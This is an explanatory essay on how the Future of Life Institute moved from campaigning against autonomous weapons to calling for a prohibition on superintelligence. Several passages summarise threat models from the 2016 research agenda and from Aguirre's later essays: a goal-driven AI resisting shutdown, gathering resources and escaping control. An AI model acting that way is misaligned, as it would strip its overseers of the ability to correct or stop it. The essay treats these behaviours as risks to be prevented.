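# The Future of Life Institute's shift from autonomous weapons to a ban on superintelligence

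## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what did it first ask for?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly artificial intelligence. It funds research, runs public campaigns and lobbies governments. Its best-known demands in the 2010s were for AI safety research and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Since 2023 it has gone further, calling first for a pause in training the largest AI models and then for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most or essentially all cognitive tasks. Whether FLI changed its mind depends partly on what it wanted at the start, which is fairly clear from its early letters.

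Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our history* dates both the founding and a launch event at MIT to May of that year. Volunteers ran FLI at first. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) quotes its early description of itself as a group "working to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", meaning threats to the survival of the species. FLI's 2015 mission statement was vaguer and more hopeful, with talk of "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". By late 2026 FLI had more than 35 full-time staff and described its work as steering transformative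 technologies towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Such a weapon need not be clever. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney who helped to organise several of FLI's campaigns, told Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, that armies would begin by fielding "stupid AI" that cannot tell combatants from civilians. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence lies beyond it. Neither has to be a weapon. The two worries are therefore logically separate, because cheap autonomous weapons could do enormous harm even if AGI never arrives.

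Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. The talks in Geneva began informally in 2014 and became official in 2017, according to DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* (2018). The expert group that conducts them adopts its reports by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up what most states want. Even so, the treaty has produced bans. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, cites a 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers.

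### The research letter of January 2015

At least one founder, Tegmark, was writing about superintelligence before FLI's launch. In April 2014 he published "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines" in the Huffington Post with Stephen Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook (cited in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, 2019).

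FLI's first public request was much milder than that title. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and industry to Puerto Rico, together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and an open letter came out of the meeting. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in an interview with Tegmark for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, trace the conference and the letter to his resolution, on New Year's Day, to stop complaining about things without trying to fix them. (The conference opened the next day, so the planning must be older than the resolution.)

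The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommended more research on keeping capable AI systems reliable and good for society, so that they "do what we want them to do". It mentioned neither weapons nor superintelligence. It is hard to think of an AI researcher who would have objected to it, and over 8,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, the heads of several industrial laboratories and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman.

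The attached document, later published as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), has a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half includes weapons as one of five topics for legal and ethical research, and discusses them there only through questions. Can autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law? If states ought to ban them, as some organisations had suggested, can autonomy be defined precisely enough, and can the ban be enforced? If the weapons are lawful, how can armies keep particular humans responsible for what they do? The computer science section adds that people may want to keep "some form of meaningful human control" over vehicles and weapons platforms, but the document never calls for a ban.

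The long-term half concerns AI that would learn with human-like breadth and "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". Russell and colleagues did not estimate the chance of this, but argued that it is not negligible and so justifies modest spending on research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also argued that such a system might be hard to control. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not complete the task once it was off. It has a similar reason to gather resources and freedom of action, which help with almost any task. They proposed work on systems without these tendencies, on "containers" for AI that might misbehave outside them, and on ways to verify programs that modify themselves. Finally, they discussed superintelligent machines and the "intelligence explosion",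 a rapid and sustained self-improvement by AI. They quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers, who were sceptical on the whole that an explosion would happen but wanted more research on the idea.

So superintelligence was a concern from the start, and was discussed at far greater length than weapons. The three researchers wanted it studied and showed no wish to stop its development. They rejected the label "anti-AI" outright.

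Money followed within weeks. Musk gave $10 million for a research programme, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. On 1 July 2015 FLI named 37 teams, out of nearly 300 applicants, that would share about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Some $6 million was to come from Musk's gift, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. (The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* has a slightly lower total, $6.5 million.)

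The grants covered both of FLI's themes. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was funded to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Heather Roff to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". Roff's grant was worth $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, or about 2 percent of the total. Other teams' topics included inferring human preferences from behaviour, getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and the economics of automation.

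### The weapons letter of July 2015

Less than four weeks after the grants, a second open letter made a different kind of demand. GBH (2015) reported that the letter was Russell's idea. Walsh took the lead on it, and FLI helped to organise it and hosted the signatures. Russell and Walsh presented it in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The letter's official date is 28 July, the day the conference opened, though the press had the text a day earlier. The CCW had met to discuss autonomous weapons that April, and Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

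The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them would qualify. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones would not, because humans make all the targeting decisions for them. The signatories forecast that deploying autonomous weapons would be feasible, in practice if not in law, "within years, not decades".

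They argued for a ban mainly because they feared an arms race. They conceded that machines might spare the lives of the owner's soldiers, and noted that this could also make it easier to go to war, but they did not try to settle that dispute. They thought it more important that if one major military power pushed ahead, the others would almost certainly follow. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or expensive materials, every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market and be bought by terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find them ideal for assassinations or for killing members of one ethnic group. The proposed ban covered "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", so it would not affect defensive systems.

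These weapons are frightening because they are cheap, which also makes a ban on them hard to enforce, and the letter doesn't mention verification. Tegmark offered a partial answer in a 2018 interview with VentureBeat. He thought a lone builder with a home-made drone would remain a nuisance, whereas a superpower making millions of them would put them in everyone's hands. On his view, a ban has to stop mass production but can survive some cheating. He seems right about where the worst danger lies, but such a ban still requires the superpowers to agree.

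The letter's signatories also argued from professional self-interest. They wrote that most chemists and biologists want nothing to do with chemical and biological weapons, and that AI researchers likewise did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building autonomous weapons, which could provoke a public backlash and deprive society of AI's benefits.

By 2022, Tegmark considered the forecast fulfilled. He told Wiblin and Harris that a UN report had described Turkish-made drones in Libya hunting down and killing people on their own. When asked how the drones had picked their targets, he said the manufacturer had kept this secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how autonomous the drones were.

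On the day of the announcement, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed, according to Tegmark (2015) in *Open letter on AI weapons*. The total has since passed 34,000. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) highlights Musk, Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also signed, according to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

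### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which led to 23 principles for the development of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover both autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Principle 18 reads, in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." This is weaker than the 2015 letter because it doesn't call for a ban, and some of the researchers Conn interviewed about it were unimpressed. Dan Weld of the University of Washington complained that it had no "operational form", since each side in a race can insist that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that the other should relax. Bart Selman of Cornell agreed that states should avoid such a race but thought that whether they can was a much harder question.

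The last five principles cover longer-term issues, including superintelligence. Under these principles, researchers should make no strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, and should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. AI systems that improve or copy themselves must be under "strict safety and control measures". Anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", and for all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. These are conditions on how to build superintelligence, so anyone who signed them accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that somebody might build it.

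Tegmark made the same distinction in the VentureBeat interview. He wanted an international ban on autonomous weapons, which he hoped to see within ten years, but for superintelligence he recommended "safety engineering". His model was NASA before the Apollo 11 launch, when engineers worked through everything that could go wrong because they would have no chance to learn from a mistake.

### *Slaughterbots* and the pledge

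FLI's most effective piece of publicity was *Slaughterbots*, a film of under eight minutes that it released with Russell in November 2017. In its fictional near future, swarms of small, cheap drones recognise faces and kill people who match a preset description, including political opponents. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from Russell's own research centre, mentions terrorist attacks as well as assassinations. Russell then appears as himself and warns that "the window to act is closing fast". Common Dreams (2017) reported that the film was meant to raise support for a global ban. Tegmark answered the objection that bans do not work by saying that some states had cheated on the bioweapons treaty, but the stigma it created had kept almost all biotechnology funding civilian (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at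 UN*).

According to Wareham, Russell showed the film on 13 November at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in Geneva, on the first day of the first official expert meeting on autonomous weapons. FLI's history page places the screening at the CCW meeting, which is only loosely accurate. Eighty-six countries took part in the meeting, and by its end 22 states supported a ban, including three new supporters. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed even a politically binding measure. A speaker from DeepMind told the delegates that his company favoured a ban. Wareham credits the film with a great deal of press coverage, but not with changing any government's position. FLI counts over 100 million views of the film across all channels.

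With no treaty in sight, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked people to bind themselves by signing its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which Tegmark announced on 18 July 2018 at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm. That date comes from FLI's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), and Fortune (2018) also places the pledge's publication at the conference. The pledge itself is dated 6 June 2018, and FLI's history page also gives June, but the dates on FLI's web pages are a poor guide to when announcements were made. The page for the July 2015 weapons letter, for example, is dated February 2016.

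The pledge rests on the principle that nobody should ever leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. The signatories' moral objection was that nobody might be culpable for a machine's decision to kill. They also warned that such weapons would destabilise every country, because they remove the risk and difficulty of killing and make it hard to trace who did it. The signatories called on governments to pass laws against the weapons and promised, in the meantime, to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. The press release's definition of the weapons excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons.

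More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the day it was announced. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk signed as individuals. Many of the signatories had also signed earlier appeals to the UN, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) points out that they had never before promised individually not to develop autonomous weapons. The pledge had no inspectors or penalties, so its value depended on the signatories keeping it.

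The signatories also gave a reason for urgency that applies beyond weapons. They wrote that a single group acting alone could start an arms race that the international community "lacks the technical tools and global governance ...". The following month, FLI's representative spoke at the CCW on behalf of nearly 4,000 researchers who wanted negotiations on a legally binding instrument. The delegates reached no conclusions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories* (2018).

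## Why did it see autonomous weapons as a test case for more powerful AI?

The signatories of the 2018 pledge had warned that the world lacked the means to manage an AI arms race. Two years later Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, argued that this was a reason to work on autonomous weapons. He was writing for FLI on two online forums popular with effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to decide where money and effort do the most good. Many of them worried about AI that might one day escape human control, and Aguirre had the impression that some thought autonomous weapons unimportant by comparison. He argued that the weapons mattered because governing them would be practice for governing AGI, some of them were weapons of mass destruction, and they made war more likely to start or escalate.

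### Practice for AGI

Aguirre saw these parallels between the two problems:

- Rivals have a natural incentive to race, and racing is dangerous.
- Armed forces will certainly take part in developing autonomous weapons, and may take part in developing AGI.
- National governments are likely to involve themselves in both.
- Developers are likely to keep secrets, and some knowledge is dangerous to publish.
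- It is unclear who bears responsibility for what the system does.
- People may fail to predict the system's behaviour, or lose control of it.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

The first of these matters most. A company or country that thinks coming second would be a catastrophe will neglect safety to come first. Aguirre thought rivals could avoid this only by agreement, and that the necessary institutions would not appear quickly or without groundwork. Bodies that already worked on AI governance, such as the OECD, tended to leave out military matters because this made agreement easier, so they were getting no practice at the hardest part.

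He also considered autonomous weapons the easiest case. The public disliked them, and few companies made money from them yet. AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race. When FLI polled researchers on the draft Asilomar principles, the one about autonomous weapons got the most support. Aguirre wanted only a partial ban, starting with small anti-personnel weapons, which are easy to abuse and offer major powers little military advantage. Systems that shoot down missiles would stay legal, and diplomats would negotiate over everything in between.

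In the FLI podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Emilia Javorsky, who led FLI's advocacy on these weapons, said that if the world could not agree that AI shouldn't kill people on the basis of sensor data, "we are completely toast". Russell hoped that drawing a line at physical weapons would also weaken the habit of treating AI in general as a race. He compared AGI to a digital newspaper, since one reader's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's.

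The sharpest critic in the comments was Kyle Bogosian, who had already written against campaigns of this kind. He thought a ban on autonomous weapons would set the wrong precedent, because the aim should be to prepare to develop AGI safely, not to ban it. Aguirre answered that armies would still have plenty of non-lethal and defensive systems to practise on. He wanted to set a precedent for rival powers to agree on which decisions people may hand to machines, and then enforce that agreement. He did not call for a ban on AGI in his post or his reply.

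Another commenter saw at least a 30 percent chance that the first powerful AGI would come from scientific or commercial work, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, accepted that the weapons work would then matter less, but defended it as planning for several scenarios. He also said publicly, well before the pause letter, that if he had to choose between a weapons treaty and a sensible treaty on powerful AI, the second was "clearly more important". He doubted that he would have to choose, because he expected each to help the other.

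### Weapons of mass destruction

Russell had this argument in mind when he conceived *Slaughterbots*. He told Crowder (2017) that the film was meant to show how such weapons lend themselves to mass killing, since nothing limits the number that an attacker can send. Aguirre similarly defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many people with very little support. Guns do not meet this definition. *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones, 2021), written for FLI, explains that an army that buys twice as many guns must also recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them, whereas one person can activate a swarm of any size.

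Aguirre estimated that killing 100,000 people with drones would cost $40 million. He reasoned that a mass-produced drone might cost $100, which he doubled to $200 to allow for delivery. If half of the drones kill someone, each death costs $400 and the attack takes 200,000 drones. By comparison, he estimated that a nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development, and that a 100-kiloton strike on San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people.

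All three inputs are assumptions. The $100 is a guess about near-future manufacturing, and Aguirre gave no evidence for the doubling or the 50 percent success rate. The result depends heavily on them. With a $1,000 drone and a 5 percent success rate, each death would cost $40,000, and 100,000 deaths would cost $4 billion. A large state could still afford that, but the weapon would no longer be cheap.

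Bogosian thought success rates would be poor. Drones at that price could fly only about 100 metres, he wrote, and those with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one shipping container would need half an hour to cover a radius of ten kilometres. By then people would have heard the drones or been warned by phone, and most people are indoors or in vehicles anyway. He pointed out that three years after *Slaughterbots* nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested they were not so easy to make or so useful.

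Aguirre replied that the film was meant to be speculative, and that nuclear war was a real risk even though it had not happened either. He accused Bogosian of assuming that attackers would improve very little while defenders protected every soft target. As evidence that firms were already building such weapons, he cited the Kargu, a Turkish drone. The Kargu only partly supports his claim. Russell said in the podcast that it was about the size of a football and that its maker advertised face recognition and autonomous attack, but he knew of no demonstration in which thousands of drones fought as a unit. The largest he could recall involved about 250. He thought a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could close the gap in under two years.

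Terrorists are the weakest part of the scenario. Paul Scharre called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. He agreed that the technology existed. But according to the passage in Mind Matters (2018), he thought the scenario also required governments to mass-produce micro-drones for mass killing and then lose them to terrorists, the terrorists to carry out large coordinated attacks, and every defence to fail. Aguirre conceded that for attacks that kill more than a thousand people, small states making or buying the weapons were a far greater risk than a rogue terrorist group, though he expected some of the weapons to leak.

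Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risks, define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They judged that swarms were unlikely to kill that many in the near term, because production was limited and existing means of mass destruction were still more competitive on cost. By Aguirre's figures, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, which is little money for a state. The disagreement is therefore about those figures, which he had not established.

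### War by accident

Aguirre's third argument began with a worry from FLI's earlier letters, that leaders may use force more readily when they lose few soldiers and the attack is hard to trace. He worried more about what happens when autonomous weapons fight each other. A commander wants to know what a weapon will do, but an enemy can exploit a weapon that behaves predictably. Each side therefore has reason to make its weapons unpredictable and fast, until they react to one another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

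Against this he had to set the soldiers whom the machines would spare, and he did so with a small model. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a war between human armies, that the war has a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear exchange, and that the exchange would kill M people. If machines replace the soldiers, the N deaths disappear but the probability becomes Py. Expected deaths are:

- with human soldiers, N + Pn·M
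- with autonomous weapons, Py·M

Subtracting the first from the second gives the extra deaths that the machines cause, (Py − Pn)·M − N. Aguirre's post instead has (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from his terms. By his formula, the machines cause extra deaths if they raise the risk of nuclear war at all, however many soldiers they save. By the corrected formula, they cause extra deaths only if the rise in probability is greater than N/M.

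The slip makes little practical difference. If N is 50,000 and M is 1 billion, the bottom of Aguirre's range of 1 to 7 billion, the break-even rise is 50,000 divided by 1 billion, or 0.005 percentage points. If autonomous weapons raised the chance of nuclear war from 1 percent to 1.005 percent, they would cancel the benefit of saving every soldier. A rise of a full percentage point would mean a net expected loss of 9.95 million lives.

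But under the same model, if autonomous weapons *lowered* the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point, they would save 10.05 million lives, and Aguirre's argument would become an argument for building them. The result depends almost entirely on whether Py is greater than Pn, which is only an assumption in the model.

Bogosian partly accepted this reasoning. Wars involving states killed about 87,000 people a year, he wrote, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. Aguirre had supposed that autonomous weapons might raise the risk of nuclear war by a tenth of its existing level. Assuming a 10 percent baseline risk and 4 billion deaths in a nuclear war, Bogosian calculated that this would mean 40 million expected deaths. He conceded that nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects, but thought a rise of a tenth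 was too pessimistic. Even so, on his numbers, a rise of less than a five-hundredth of the existing level would outweigh the 650,000 lives saved.

He expected little or no rise because he thought a clash was less likely to escalate if fewer people died at the start. Lin-Greenberg (2022) found some support for this in *Wargame of Drones*. Lin-Greenberg gave national security professionals a crisis in which an enemy shoots down an American aircraft, and varied whether it had a crew. The players showed more restraint when it was a drone. Russia showed a similar pattern in 2015. It took no visible action when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later.

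The same absence of a crew makes leaders more willing to send drones, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledged and as *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter State Crisis* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests. If drones doubled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalates, the overall risk would not change. Lin-Greenberg's drones were remotely piloted, and people chose how to respond to their loss, so his results do not apply to machines that provoke each other at speed. In a single exploratory wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation, and the researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that AI's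 effect on nuclear stability may change as people gain experience with it, and depends fundamentally on whether states can still retaliate after a first strike.

Aguirre's assumption is therefore plausible but unproved. Even Scharre, who dismissed the mass-killing scenario, had concluded in his dissertation that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably undermine stability. A more awkward problem is that the escalation argument mostly concerns large weapons fighting each other, whereas Aguirre wanted to ban small anti-personnel drones first and leave much of the rest to negotiation. Maas and colleagues see the greater danger in AI used in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems, which a ban on such drones would not cover.

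### Would a failed treaty bode ill for AGI?

Several commenters doubted that a treaty would achieve anything. One complained that FLI assumed good legislation existed without making the case for any. Another thought that requiring a human "in the loop" might only mean somebody in an office pressing "confirm" every time. Aguirre replied that armed forces would adopt some policy on these weapons whether or not groups like FLI took part. This is a fair answer to people who dislike regulation in general, but it does not show that any particular treaty would work.

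Bogosian also objected to the moral case against the weapons. He argued that hard questions about how a weapon should behave are a reason to design it carefully, and that opponents would have to show that designers would choose wrong answers. Aguirre thought the burden was on anyone who creates a new system for killing people to show that it complies with international law. He also thought people could see that limits on the weapons mattered without settling the question first.

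Aguirre, like Tegmark, cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Russell was less comfortable with it, noting in the podcast that the convention had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Checking software would not solve the verification problem for drones, because an owner can make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous by changing the code. Russell wanted a treaty to require firing circuits with no physical connection to the on-board computer, and a fixed ratio of human control stations to weapons. If weapons treaties are practice for AGI, negotiators might learn from them how to handle verification problems like this one.

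They might also learn that agreement is out of reach. If autonomous weapons are the easiest case, failing to ban them would be more informative than succeeding. States that cannot give up an unpopular weapon of little military value are unlikely to give up a technology that promises enormous wealth and power. A successful ban would leave open whether they would give up that technology. Bogosian denied that the case was easy. He expected defence companies and national security concerns to work against a treaty, increasingly as the weapons became more useful, and thought states would find it easier to agree about civilian AI. Aguirre answered that an agreement on something armies care little about would prove little. Both seem to be right, which is a problem for the idea of an easy test, because the weapons are a good test only to the extent that armies want them.

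AGI may also be easier to restrict than autonomous weapons in some respects. Small drones need no rare materials, but Maas and colleagues note that training the most advanced AI takes increasing amounts of computing hardware and expertise, which could limit how far it spreads. A government also expects to use its autonomous weapons against others, whereas an AGI that escaped control would endanger the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason for restraint.

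A failed weapons treaty would be strong evidence against a worldwide agreement on AGI that needs every state's consent, but much weaker evidence against a deal among the few states able to build it. Founders Pledge shares Aguirre's fears about great-power war, but its report for philanthropists, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, does not present a treaty ban as the most tractable solution. It recommends confidence-building measures among the states most likely to use the weapons, possibly beginning with talks between two of them. Founders Pledge later cited one such success, a public commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

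## How did it come to call for a ban on superintelligence?

When Aguirre defended the weapons campaign as practice for governing AGI, FLI was asking only for regulation of advanced AI. It wrote to the European Commission about AI rules in 2020, and in 2022 it lobbied for the EU's planned AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. The first draft of the Act sorted AI systems by intended use, which left a gap for models that people can use for almost anything.

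### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's next open letter is dated eight days later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". OpenAI had written that independent review might "at some point" be important before training future systems, and the letter said that point had come.

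The six-month pause that FLI proposed would have applied to only a few companies, and only to the training of their most powerful models. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that existing products could stay on the market and most research could continue. The pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, which is a rough measure of a model's power. FLI admitted that its wider programme, which included new regulators, audits and liability for harm, would take longer than six months. It also believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure from competitors, much as it had argued that states race to build weapons they would be better off without.

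Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it became public. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later more than 33,000. Someone had shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters added false names that FLI had to remove. The genuine signatories included Musk, Wozniak, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and three research scientists at DeepMind. The list of prominent signatories includes none of DeepMind's founders, who had all signed the weapons pledge in 2018.

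The best-known objection came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Angelina McMillan-Major. The letter's first note cites this 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The three complained that the letter left out the harms AI was already causing. FLI answered that it cared about those harms too, and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. The critics were partly right. The signatories did mention propaganda and lost jobs, but FLI raised discrimination and bias only in its later answers, and a pause on larger models would have done nothing about systems already in use.

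No lab paused, and six months later Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, without being called Luddites. He thought the letter had succeeded overwhelmingly by that measure, and cited hearings in the US Senate. It was a convenient measure to announce afterwards, because in March FLI had called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope", though people can hope for things they don't expect.

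### Why FLI asked for more

Tegmark's first reason was that AGI and superintelligence seemed closer. He told Albergotti that three years earlier most experts had thought AI with GPT-4's command of language was decades away. Company leaders and researchers he spoke to had since moved their forecasts for AGI from decades to "two years from now, one year from now". He said that forecasts on the website Metaculus at the time put AGI in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of it.

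Those forecasts did not keep getting shorter. In late 2025 the podcaster Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, gave Metaculus's estimate for the first true AGI as 2033, though he may have been using a question with a stricter definition. Tegmark had said he was humble about dates, and his argument depends only on there being a serious chance that the technology will arrive before governments are ready.

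His other reason was loss of control. He cited Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control once they outsmarted people, and said nobody had convincingly refuted it. He thought people had worried less about this because they assumed they had decades to solve the problem. He compared the companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in thick fog, with a lot of money just past the edge. He said many of the companies imagined that whoever got there first would gain enough power to stop the others.

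FLI set out its general position in June 2024, opposing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity and favouring AI that solves practical problems. The following March, Aguirre (2025) argued in *Keep the Future Human* for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence", a much stronger demand than a six-month pause. He expected that on the present course people would lose control of powerful AI and that it would badly undermine society. He also thought the people building it had already conceded the danger, because the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. Their signatures are good evidence that the worry is not confined to campaigners, but weaker evidence for a ban, since the same leaders went on building.

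A later essay, *Control Inversion*, disputes the idea that a company or country could gain power by winning the race. Its subtitle describes superintelligent agents that "would absorb power, not grant it". If Aguirre is right, whoever reaches superintelligence first will be unable to use that lead against the others, because they will have lost control of the system. Racing would then be irrational even for someone who cared only about power. The argument depends on whether developers could control such a system, which is also the point on which FLI's opponents disagree with it most.

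### The superintelligence statement

FLI launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries a date five months after the launch. In one sentence, the statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

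The principle was partly anticipated in the pause letter, whose signatories had written that powerful AI should be developed "only once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Taken literally, that is a conditional ban, and it covers far more than superintelligence. But to act on it, they had asked only for a six-month pause.

FLI gave two definitions of what it wanted to prohibit. On the statement's page, superintelligence can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, it outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at 60 percent of tasks would meet the second definition but fall far short of the first. A law with the looser wording might ban a highly capable but harmless research tool, while the stricter wording could leave a dangerous system legal because it was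 bad at a few tasks.

The signatories were a much odder mixture than in 2023. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, signed alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counts eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. The total had reached 71,390 by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, so most signatories signed in the first weeks.

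The signatories did not all agree on what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say might cause human extinction. Tegmark said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it". Russell's description fits the first condition, scientific agreement on safety, but not the second, public support. The prohibition would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it.

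### Do 95 percent of Americans oppose a race?

FLI released a poll with the statement, which Tegmark summed up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports an online survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm weighted the sample to match the population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

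According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73 percent of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12 percent opposed strong regulation. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 percent wanted it "as quickly as possible".

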